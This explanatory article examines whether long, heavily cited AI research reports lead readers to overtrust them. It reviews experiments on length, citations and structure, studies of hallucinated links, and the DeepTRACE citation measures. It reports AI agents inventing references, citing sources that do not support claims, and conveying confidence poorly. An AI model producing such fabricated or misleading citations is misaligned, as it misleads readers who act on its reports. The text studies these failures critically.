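# Overreliance on long, heavily cited AI research reports

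## AI research reports and what overreliance on them means

An AI research report is a long, structured, cited document that an AI agent writes after searching for and reading many sources. The agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. It calls a search engine, opens pages, and uses what it finds to decide what to look up next. These tools appeared in late 2024. OpenAI and Google call theirs Deep Research, and Anthropic calls its version Research. A user asks a question and minutes later gets a document that looks like the work of a consultant or research assistant.

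Critics say that long, heavily cited AI reports persuade readers more than their accuracy warrants, because few readers open the sources. Defenders reply that anyone who wants to can check the citations, and that sensible users treat a report as a draft. Many of the relevant experiments used short AI answers, so their findings may not apply to full reports.

### How an agent makes a report

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article on medical uses, describes the agents' work as planning, searching, retrieving, reading, synthesizing and citing, in that order. Older chatbots with web access typically fetch one batch of documents and answer from it, while a research agent reads what it finds, rewrites its query and searches again. OpenAI's and Google's help pages, *Deep research in ChatGPT* and *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, both describe a research plan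 that the user can edit before the search starts. Google says the wait is usually 5 to 10 minutes.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the most detailed account by a developer of how an AI research system works. A lead agent plans a strategy and starts several subagents, each with its own part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and send condensed findings back. The lead agent combines the findings, then either starts more searches or finishes the report. A separate program, the CitationAgent, then checks the documents and the report to find where citations belong. Anthropic writes that this "ensures all claims are properly attributed to their sources".

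In Anthropic's design, a reference is closer to the result of a language model searching, after the sentence is written, for a passage that fits it. A reader may assume the reference shows where the writer got the sentence. OpenAI instead trained its model to cite specific sentences or passages as part of the research task.

The finished reports are built for use at work. ChatGPT opens a report in a full-screen view with a table of contents, a list of sources, and a history of the research process. Users can download it as a Word file or PDF, and Gemini exports to Google Docs, so a report can easily reach people who never saw the chat it came from.

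### What developers promise and what they warn

When OpenAI launched its tool on 2 February 2025, it promised a "comprehensive report at the level of a research analyst". *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch post, said every output would be "fully documented, with clear citations", and so easy to verify. OpenAI also wrote that citing each claim is part of what separates a quick summary from "a well-documented, verified answer". "Verified" is an overstatement, since someone still has to compare the claim with the source.

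Further down, under "Limitations", OpenAI warned that the tool sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it states invented facts, and sometimes draws incorrect inferences, though less often than earlier ChatGPT models by the company's own evaluations. It might also fail to distinguish authoritative information from rumour. OpenAI described it as weak at calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often it is right, "often failing to convey uncertainty accurately". This may be the most serious of these limitations for overreliance, because a report that sounds equally sure throughout doesn't show readers where it is likely to be wrong.

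OpenAI still promotes its research tool while warning users to check the output. *Deep research* (2025), a user guide that the company last updated in September 2026, recommends the tool for "high-stakes, source-heavy work" in consulting, finance and law, and describes the output as traceable. It also tells users to "Validate before relying" and to review the underlying sources, especially for decisions, publication or high-stakes topics. OpenAI therefore recommends the tool for the same kind of work that it most wants users to check. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a general OpenAI help page, warns of fabricated studies and citations and adds that "Confidence isn't reliability". In an early test of Gemini's Deep Research, the news site The Decoder found a shorter warning from Google, a line under the chat window telling users that Gemini can make mistakes and that they should double-check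 it.

A document can be easy to verify and still contain errors. But the reader has to do the verifying, even though they used the tool to avoid reading dozens of sources.

### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Trust is a belief or feeling about a system, while reliance is acting on a claim or repeating it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions people make with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on this distinction because measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on the advice appropriately.

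Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 80 of them are right. A reader who accepts every claim over-relies on the 20 wrong ones, while a reader who rejects every claim under-relies on the 80 right ones. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a research synthesis for Microsoft, sorts the possible outcomes into a two-by-two grid by whether the output is correct and whether the user accepts it. The table fills in that grid for these two readers and for a hypothetical third who checks claims with some skill.

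| Reader | Right claims accepted | Right claims rejected (underreliance) | Wrong claims accepted (overreliance) | Wrong claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks with some skill | 76 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

The reader who accepts everything gets 80 verdicts right without using any judgement. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because they use that term only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

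The table doesn't show how any of these readers feels about the tool or its report. An analyst with a deadline in an hour may rely heavily on a tool she trusts little, pasting all 100 claims into a memo. Her colleague may admire the same report without using any of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system.

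The count also leaves out how much harm each error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, argues that the two errors are not equally harmful. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), however, argues that underreliance can do as much harm. Both can be true, because the harm depends largely on what the reader falls back on. Rejecting 80 correct claims does little harm to a reader who has a good library and a free week, but a lot to one who has neither.

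Counting claims also misses whatever the report left out. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Overreliance on AI is one of the main barriers to user success*, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers omission the harder problem for research tools because checking the references catches most invented facts but cannot easily reveal a crucial detail that the agent's searches never found.

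Overreliance in the full sense covers both accepting wrong claims and being more confident in a report than its accuracy justifies. If the reader who accepts all 100 claims expects about 20 of them to be wrong, and uses the report only where she can tolerate that many errors, she over-relies on 20 claims by the table but is not overconfident in the report. Another reader, who is 95 per cent confident in each claim, expects 5 errors when there are 20, so his confidence exceeds the report's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

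Passi and colleagues take a similar distinction from earlier work by Fok and Weld. Under an outcome-graded standard, people rely on AI appropriately if they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Under a strategy-graded standard, they do so if accepting an output was reasonable given how often the system is right. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent. If the person is unsure, follows the AI and hits a rare error, the outcome was bad but the strategy was sound. The complaint about AI research reports is mostly about strategy and confidence, since nobody can avoid accepting some wrong claims in a long document that someone or something else wrote.

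### The charge as an argument

Almost since these tools appeared, critics have warned that their reports can look more reliable than they are. Willison wrote in February 2025 that a multi-page document with headings, citations and confident arguments can give "the misleading impression of a PhD level research assistant". The same month, Raffaele Ciriello, a lecturer in business information systems, wrote in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) that the reports were polished but had serious flaws. More generally, Ibrahim and colleagues describe citations and structured responses as "expert mimicry" and argue that users come to mistake stylistic polish for reliability.

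Features that a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, headings or the number of citations, are surface cues. With that term the charge runs as follows:

1. Length, structure and citations raise readers' belief in a report.
2. These surface cues do not track accuracy. A longer or more heavily cited report is no likelier to be right.
3. Readers seldom check the sources.
4. So readers believe AI research reports more firmly than their accuracy warrants.

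Evidence that surface cues such as length and citations raise belief does not by itself show that readers overrely on reports, because they may have believed too little to begin with. Suppose readers would give a claim in a plain paragraph a 60 per cent chance of being right and the same claim in a full report 80 per cent, and that 80 per cent of the claims are in fact right. The form of the report has then moved readers from too little belief to the right amount, though for no good reason. If they start at 80 per cent and rise to 95, they are overrelying on the report. An experiment that compares only the two formats cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to measure how accurate the claims are.

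The premise about accuracy is stronger than critics need. They need only show that belief rises faster than accuracy does. An agent that reads more sources might both cite more and err less, so a surface cue such as the number of citations could track accuracy a little, and readers could still give that cue far too much weight.

Infrequent checking does harm only in proportion to the errors it misses. In the earlier example, 20 of the report's 100 claims are wrong. A reader who checks the sources for 10 claims chosen at random, and catches every error among them, will find 2 errors on average and miss 18. Finding those 2 is still useful if she then lowers her confidence in the 90 claims she didn't check, whereas a reader who checks nothing has no such evidence to go on.

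### The case for the reports

People who defend the tools mostly concede that the reports contain errors. They argue that a report is a fast first draft and a guide to the sources, and that competent users treat it that way. OpenAI tells people to use ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source" and to visit the links when accuracy matters. Wong and colleagues want doctors to treat the agents as assistive tools, not as "pseudoexperts", and expect the agents to save time by gathering material early and narrowing what a person has to verify.

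In *Is Deep Research deep?*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), describes using Deep Research while drafting a book that took him into literature he did not know well. He asked it a question, got a fairly long answer with references, immediately located each reference by its DOI or ISBN, and then read the abstract or a review to see whether the summary was fair. He found this much quicker than searching Google Scholar, and better at turning up strands of literature that his own search terms would have missed. He counts the known risk of invented references as an advantage, because it forces him to check them. He points out that human scholars often copy citations from one another without checking, sometimes through a chain that ends in a source that does not support the claim.

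On this view, citations make it possible to check an answer, because a doubtful reader can click through to a source instead of starting the search from scratch.

One reader objected that, on this description, Quiggin was doing the research himself, and was researching abstracts. The Decoder agreed that the tools are suited to gathering sources and getting a flawed first overview, but warned that the effort of fact-checking may outweigh the benefit. This is a central objection to the defence, because if a proper check takes as long as doing the research by hand, people will either stop using the tool or stop checking.

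### What each side would have to show

The critics are right only if readers believe the same claims more when the report is longer, more structured or more heavily cited, and if accuracy does not rise as much as belief across the reports people actually get. Readers would also have to use claims without opening most of the sources, and miss errors that opening them would have exposed. Confirming the criticism would require comparing belief and accuracy for the same reports and finding that belief is higher. A collection of embarrassing mistakes does not establish any of this, because a reader whose trust matches the reports' accuracy already expects some mistakes.

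Defenders of these reports also need evidence about how people use them. Citations make checking possible, but users would have to open the sources before acting on claims or passing them on. The links would have to lead to real sources, and readers would have to be able to tell whether a source supports the sentence citing it. All this would have to take less effort than finding the material unaided. One careful economist shows that such use is possible, but not that it is common, either in general or among the people whose decisions matter most.

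The two sides could also each be right about different readers. More citations give readers who open the links more chances to catch an error, but they can only add confidence for readers who never open them.

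## Why length, structure and citations raise readers' trust

One criticism of AI research reports is that their length, structure and citations make readers believe them more. Social psychologists studied a version of this effect long before chatbots existed. In their account, a reader needs some knowledge of the subject to weigh an argument, and a reason to make the effort. A reader who lacks either still has to form an opinion, and tends to base it on whatever is easy to see, such as how many arguments there are or how expert the writer seems.

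Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on simple cues such as the number of arguments. In a 1984 paper, they varied how much an issue mattered to student readers and gave them either three or nine arguments that were all strong or all weak. The number of arguments had more effect on students with little personal stake in the issue, while the quality of the arguments had more effect on those with a greater stake.

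People who request an AI research report on an unfamiliar subject may care a great deal about the answer but have little ability to evaluate the report. If the theory applies to AI text, surface cues should sway them more than they sway specialists reading in their own field.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of how length affects trust, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 people in the United States through an online panel and showed each of them 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and a short explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

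In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The researchers measured how often readers put more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Readers scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which readers never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the usable information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

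Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, though the study's design probably exaggerates this. The researchers chose questions so that the models' internal confidence was spread evenly from low to high. This made hard questions more common than usual, and the models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions correctly. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high whatever the explanations looked like.

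In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the models wrote nine versions of the explanation for each question, combining three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in a median of 9 words. Short explanations had 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. For each question, roughly the same number of people saw each version, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain a difference between lengths.

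Confidence rose with each step in length. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, and they count anything above 10 as strong evidence. The factor was above 100 for short explanations over the bare answer, and 25 for long explanations over short ones. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that a difference exists, but the difference can still be small.

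Long explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference here. The certainty wording also affected readers' confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 at every step and for every model, so hedged wording is a possible remedy.

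Trusting a longer explanation more is sensible when a person wrote it. Someone who gives reasons has usually thought about the question, and people often find a wrong answer harder to explain at length than a right one. The same rule fails with a chatbot, because a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The rule is also a better defence of trusting a short explanation over a bare answer than of trusting a 95-word explanation over a 24-word one, since both of those give reasons.

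The participants in this study had little else to go on. In the multiple-choice groups they picked the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the model on the same questions. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at spotting the model's errors. Steyvers and colleagues, citing Petty and Cacioppo, conclude that readers processed the explanations at a shallow level. They also cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information. Most people who read peer reviews are specialists, so specialists may also be swayed by length.

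### Headings, lists and polish

The evidence on structure is thinner and comes mostly from arenas, websites where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models side by side, and vote for the better one. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature and cites earlier studies in which bold text, bullet points and emojis swayed voters. To keep formatting from biasing the votes, the researchers instruct the models to write plain text and use another model to remove any remaining formatting. SciArena therefore can't show how much formatting would have affected the votes.

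*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint that structure may sway readers. On a site for the general public, the team entered the same Gemini model twice, with and without web search, in an arena for ordinary chat. For tasks such as rewriting or summarizing a text, voters leaned towards the version without search. In a sample of its answers to those tasks, 74 per cent used headings or lists, against 56 per cent for the version with search. Chance could explain both differences, and the two versions differed in other ways too. The team also showed citations either in a standard style or in each company's own, chosen at random, and the style made no significant difference to votes.

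Liking an answer is also different from believing it. Readers can have good reasons to prefer headings, which make a text easier to search and check. To show that structure inflates belief, an experiment would have to present the same claims with and without it and ask readers how likely each claim is to be true. Steyvers and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on length. The claim that headings, tables of contents and a professional layout also inflate belief relies on an analogy with their result.

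### Any citation, or many

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. In March 2024 they asked 303 people to each type ten questions of their own into a website and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers cut every answer to at most three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see answers with no citations, one or five, and randomly assigned whether those citations were valid or random.

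The researchers chose the "valid" citations by running each finished answer through a Google search and attaching the top result, or the top five. ChatGPT had not used these pages, and nothing in the procedure ensured that they supported what it wrote. For the random citations, the website substituted addresses attached to earlier participants' questions. In both cases, readers saw only small numbers after the text and had to move the mouse over a number to see the address.

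Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation added 0.37 points, while the next four together added 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. Even the 0.37-point increase is less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings, so citations only slightly raised trust that was already fairly high. Readers also trusted answers to factual questions more than answers to other questions, by about the same amount as the first citation added.

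Five citations after three sentences did not raise trust more than one did, which counts against the idea that each extra reference makes readers trust a text more. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single well-chosen citation may be enough to reassure people. Readers may only check whether a text has any sources. However, the five citations were grouped together at the end of a very short text. In an AI research report, references may follow nearly every sentence, and readers may come to distrust a sentence without one. The experiment didn't test that situation.

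Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random and have nothing to do with the answer. In a regression that also accounted for participants' age, education, politics and other traits, having citations added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and making them random took away 0.27. That leaves random citations about 0.13 points above none, which fits the conclusion, but the difference is small and the regression doesn't test it directly. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, so small differences look more certain than they are.

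Participants rarely looked at the citations. They hovered over one in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8 per cent, though 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 shown a single citation. Some of that gap may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over a citation when there are five. Hovering reveals only an address, so participants probably read a source for an even smaller share of answers.

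People who looked at citations also gave lower trust ratings. When they had looked at a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, though again chance could explain the gap. Ding and colleagues interpret the lower ratings through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them, which would mean that doubtful readers check more. But seeing an irrelevant address could equally have caused the doubt, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

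Participants who looked at a random citation did not trust the next answers any less. They seem to have treated the bad source as a fault in that one answer rather than a reason to doubt the rest. This matters for anyone who hopes to judge a long report by checking a few of its sources.

### What voters reward

Search Arena has a much larger sample, but it measures preferences rather than trust. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. The answers were longer than Ding's, averaging 168 words for simple factual questions and 393 for questions that called for analysis, and they typically cited about six sources.

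To find out what sways voters, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, and predicts the chance that A beats B from the gap between them:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (feature of A − feature of B)

The feature can be anything that differs between the two answers, such as length. If d is zero, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The preference coefficient β describes how the odds shift when one answer has more of the feature and the models are otherwise equally strong. The researchers normalized the differences, so β is not the effect of one extra word or citation. With a β of 0.29, a one-unit lead on the normalized scale raises an answer's chance from 50 to about 57 per cent.

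Length had a coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to a rise to about 58 per cent in the chance that voters prefer an answer. The coefficient was less than half as large for factual questions, where a long answer has less to add, which suggests that voters don't reward length regardless of the question. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, a rise to about 55 per cent. The effect of citations was largest for questions that called for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance.

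The researchers then asked whether voters distinguish good citations from bad ones. They used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. In this analysis, irrelevant citations helped an answer nearly as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, or about 57 per cent in both cases. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect.

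The irrelevant citations in this study were harder to spot than Ding's random ones, which may explain why the result looks worse than Ding's, where random citations raised trust clearly less than valid ones. Ding's random addresses came from other people's questions, so a reader could notice the mismatch from the address alone. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected their irrelevant citations, they found pages on related topics, invented connections, and claims that differed subtly from the source. A voter would have had to open the page and read it to notice, and visitors to a free website who are comparing two chatbots have little reason to do that.

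Answers with more citations may also win more votes because models that search more widely both cite more pages and write better answers. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons when it could take in more search results, and 57.6 per cent in its normal setting. Miroyan and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, and note that accuracy and coverage may rise with the number of citations. Wider searching does less to explain why voters also favoured answers with irrelevant citations.

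Voters seemed to care what kind of source an answer cited, favouring technical sites, community blogs and social media over Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about current events. The votes are also noisy. When three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

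### Researchers prefer fewer citations

In the first phase of SciArena, 102 researchers with expertise in engineering, healthcare, natural science, or the humanities and social sciences compared long-form answers that cited papers. Both models in a comparison received the same 30 passages from the literature, so a longer list of citations could not mean that a model had searched more widely.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons. They accounted for each answer's length, how much content it had that the other lacked, and which models wrote the two answers. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, measured as Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. Four citations to the same paper score 0, four split evenly between two papers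 score 1, and four to four different papers score 2.

The researchers repeated the analysis on ResearchQA, a smaller set of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. They then had four language models judge the same pairs of answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer in a feature grows by one standard deviation. Chance could explain the values in brackets. The language model columns cover the SciArena pairs.

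| Feature | Researchers, SciArena | Researchers, ResearchQA | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.78 | +11.65 | +7.47 | +5.15 | +6.18 | +7.04 |
| Number of citations | −3.55 | −6.47 | −2.07 | (+1.41) | (−0.44) | −12.82 |
| Length | (−1.21) | +21.41 | +10.13 | +11.07 | +9.35 | (−0.04) |
| Unique content | +4.21 | (−0.22) | +11.30 | +13.52 | +18.00 | +9.17 |

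In both sets, researchers preferred answers with fewer, more varied citations. The SciArena effects are small. Having one standard deviation more citations than the competing answer lowers an answer's chance of being preferred from 50 to about 46 per cent, and the interval for the effect of citation diversity, 0.06 to 3.51 points, barely excludes zero.

The analysis estimates the effect of the number of citations while holding their diversity constant, so it largely compares answers that spread their citations in a similar way but differ in how many they include. The result therefore does not necessarily show that researchers dislike citations. Citing a paper that the answer has not already used would usually increase both number and diversity, which have opposite effects. Researchers may mainly be tired of repetition and clutter. SciArena's answers put authors' names and years in the running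 text, sometimes for four papers in a row, which is harder to read past than the small numbers in Ding's experiment. Hou and colleagues mention the extra mental load as one way that citations can affect readers.

On SciArena, researchers showed no clear preference for longer answers, but on ResearchQA, length was the feature most strongly associated with experts' preferences. Length itself may have swayed the experts, but every ResearchQA comparison involved the same two AI models, and the analysis does not account for which model wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, their quality would make length look more influential than it was.

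Researchers on ResearchQA also penalized mismatches between the citation numbers in the text and the reference list, which they could see without opening a source. An answer's chance of winning a vote fell by about 10 points for each standard deviation increase in mismatches. The annotators in both sets had access to the cited sources, but their votes don't show whether they used them. Hou and colleagues themselves warn that experts can be lazy about judging citations.

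Expertise may explain why the public rewarded more citations and researchers penalized them, which would fit the theory of persuasion. But the two arenas also differ in their questions, in how the citations looked, and in whether extra citations could reflect a better search. Neither study varied the citations while keeping everything else constant. The contrast is therefore good evidence that a longer list of references does not impress everyone, but weaker evidence that knowing the subject protects people.

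### Language models as readers

The columns for language models matter because developers increasingly use LLM judges (language models that grade text) instead of paid human graders. The four judges in this analysis could see the answers but could not open the sources. Three favoured longer answers on both sets. The exception was Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to rate answers. On ResearchQA, none of the judges reliably penalized references that did not match the text, although the human annotators did.

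Hou and colleagues then added errors to the reference lists and left the answers unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles cut the judges' preference for an answer by between 6 and 20 percentage points. Swapping the links so that they no longer matched the titles cut it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was reliable for only two of the four judges. Every judge also reacted more to a wrong past year than to a future year. A wrong link usually makes it harder for a reader to verify a claim than a wrong year does. The judges evidently respond to how references look, but it is much less clear that they respond to whether the references are valid.

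Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the best judge they tested, matched the researchers' votes only 65.1 per cent of the time.

These tastes can also influence what AI systems write, because developers train models on the preferences of people or other models. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesise that this is one reason why explanations sound more convincing than they should. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so training on their choices may push models towards writing them. If they are right, readers' preferences are partly responsible for the length that raises their trust.

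### When sources lower reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) is the main evidence against the claim that citations lead to overreliance. It measured reliance, whereas Ding and colleagues measured trust and the arenas measured preference. Its 308 participants answered factual questions using a language model's responses. They relied less on incorrect responses when sources were included, but explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect responses.

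The result for explanations agrees with Steyvers and colleagues, since an explanation mostly adds text. The result for sources and Ding's result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Citations may make an answer seem more respectable to readers who are only asked how much they trust it, while readers who have to commit to an answer can use the sources to find out that the one they were shown is wrong. Defenders of AI research reports need readers to check sources in this way, but checking a report with a hundred references takes far more work than checking one short answer.

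### From short answers to long reports

Among short answers, readers without specialist knowledge trust longer ones more. Including citations also raises their trust, though the measured effect is small. It is doubtful that a larger number of citations raises trust, and the effect of structure is largely untested here.

Many people who commission AI research reports are novices in the subject, like Steyvers's participants, even if they are experts in something else. A tax lawyer who asks for a report on battery chemistry is one example. She may have a strong reason to get the answer right, which participants in an online panel mostly lack. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, readers with a stake paid more attention to the quality of the arguments, but they could judge that quality from the text alone, and the lawyer can't. Her motive helps only if she checks the sources or asks a chemist.

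The texts in these studies limit how far the findings generalize more than the readers do. Steyvers's longest explanations had a median of 115 words, Ding's answers were at most three sentences long, and the average Search Arena answer would fit on a page. SciArena's long-form answers to scientific questions come closest to AI research reports, but a model writes each one in a single response from 30 passages, without a report's long search or layout. Steyvers and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions.

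Only one comparison in this group of studies used actual AI research reports, and it involved just four researchers. Zhao and colleagues had them spend an hour on each of several tools, including the Deep Research products of OpenAI and Google. The researchers found SciArena about as good for well-defined questions, but thought the longer reports sometimes contained more useful information for exploratory ones. The comparison did not measure how much the researchers believed what they read.

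There are reasons to expect stronger effects in a full report. Someone can read all of a 100-word explanation and may still be swayed by its length. With 5,000 words, readers will probably skim, and the less they read, the more their opinion has to depend on the report's appearance. A report also combines length, headings and citations, while the experiments mostly varied one or two features at a time.

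There are also reasons to expect weaker effects from long reports. If one citation reassures readers about as much as five, the hundredth adds very little. A longer text gives an attentive reader more chances to notice a claim she knows is false, or two passages that contradict each other. A reader who gives up on page three may also be annoyed with the report and rely on none of it, which isn't a risk with a 115-word explanation. The short-answer experiments make it likely that a report's form adds some trust among people who cannot judge its content, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

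## What a citation proves, and how often it fails

Critics of AI research reports also claim that surface features such as length and citations do not correlate with accuracy. To test this, researchers must open the cited pages and compare them with the report's text, and their results depend on what they think a citation should prove.

The review *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning made long before chatbots by F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He said that reference numbers give a medical article "an aura of scholarship", although the sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". A writer can also mislead by citing only real, sound sources but leaving out the ones that disagree.

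Suppose a report claims that heat pumps cut household heating bills by 30 per cent, and links the sentence to a web page. The table lists five things the link might establish. Each example passes the test in its row, and all but the last fail the test in the row below.

| What the citation establishes | Example |
|---|---|
| The page exists | The link opens a real page, but the page is about kitchen design |
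| The page is on the topic | The page is about heat pumps, but it puts the saving at 13 per cent |
| The page supports the claim | The page gives a saving of 30 per cent, but its author got the figure by comparing new houses with draughty old ones |
| The source is right | A careful survey of one town finds 30 per cent, but five equally careful surveys of other towns find about 10, and the report cites none of them |
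| The sources are a fair selection | The report cites all six surveys and gives the range |

The tests lower in the table take more effort and knowledge. Anyone can click a link and see whether the page is about heat pumps. Comparing a claim with a long page takes minutes, and judging whether a survey is sound takes some knowledge of the field. Judging the selection of sources requires knowing about sources the report leaves out.

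A claim can be true even if its citation fails. For example, a report may give the correct figure but link to the wrong page. Counting failed citations measures how much of a report readers can verify, which is related to how much of it is true but not the same.

### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited pages exist. The team collected ten AI systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese, and requested every page they linked to, about 23,000 in all. Two of the systems were research agents, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and the other eight were chatbots with web search.

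When a page did not load, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it had none.

Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the worst results. In its reports, 18.5 per cent of links did not load and 13.3 per cent had no archived copy. The reports averaged 113 links, so on these figures about 15 links in each led to pages that never existed. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1 per cent of links did not load, but only 3.5 per cent had no archived copy, or one or two invented links in a report with 41. Most of its dead links led to real pages that had since gone offline.

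Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than chatbots with search do, at 10.7 per cent against 4.8 per cent. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' average mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate of invented links than the chatbots' average.

The true rates of invention could be lower than the published ones, although the researchers call those lower bounds. The archive's coverage is incomplete, and a real page that it missed would count as invented. Some servers also refuse automated visitors. When the team opened 600 ambiguous links from a later experiment in a real browser, 89 per cent were live, or blocked but accessible.

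Dead links were also more common in some subjects than in others. In a second test, three chatbots answered about 2,200 questions from 32 academic and professional fields. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, 4 per cent of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in healthcare. A tool's links may therefore be reliable in one subject and less reliable in another.

Invented references have led a court to sanction a New York lawyer and have passed review in published reports, but they are the easiest of these failures to prevent. Software can test a link without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from between 5 and 16 per cent to below 1 per cent. Adding such a tool makes a report look more reliable, but the tool does not check whether the cited page supports the claim.

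### How DeepTRACE compares statements with sources

To measure support, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) split the answers of commercial research agents and AI search engines into statements and built two matrices for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. A cell in the citation matrix, C, is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. A cell in the support matrix, F, is 1 if the source backs the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model, GPT-5 by default, filled in the support matrix by comparing every statement with the text of every source.

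Here is an invented report with four statements and three sources. "Cited" marks a 1 in the citation matrix, and "backs it" marks a 1 in the support matrix.

| Statement | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cited, backs it | backs it | – |
| B | cited | backs it | – |
| C | – | cited | cited |
| D | – | – | cited, backs it |

The two main measures are:

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source backs / all relevant statements

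citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

Multiplying C and F cell by cell gives 1 only where a statement cites a source that supports it. Greetings, introductions and other filler do not count as relevant statements.

The invented report makes five citations. Two are accurate, one for A and one for D, so citation accuracy is 2/5, or 40 per cent. Only C has no support anywhere in the list, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/4, or 25 per cent. The measures differ because of statements like B. Source 2 supports B, but the report cites source 1, so a reader who follows the link finds no support for it.

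### What DeepTRACE found

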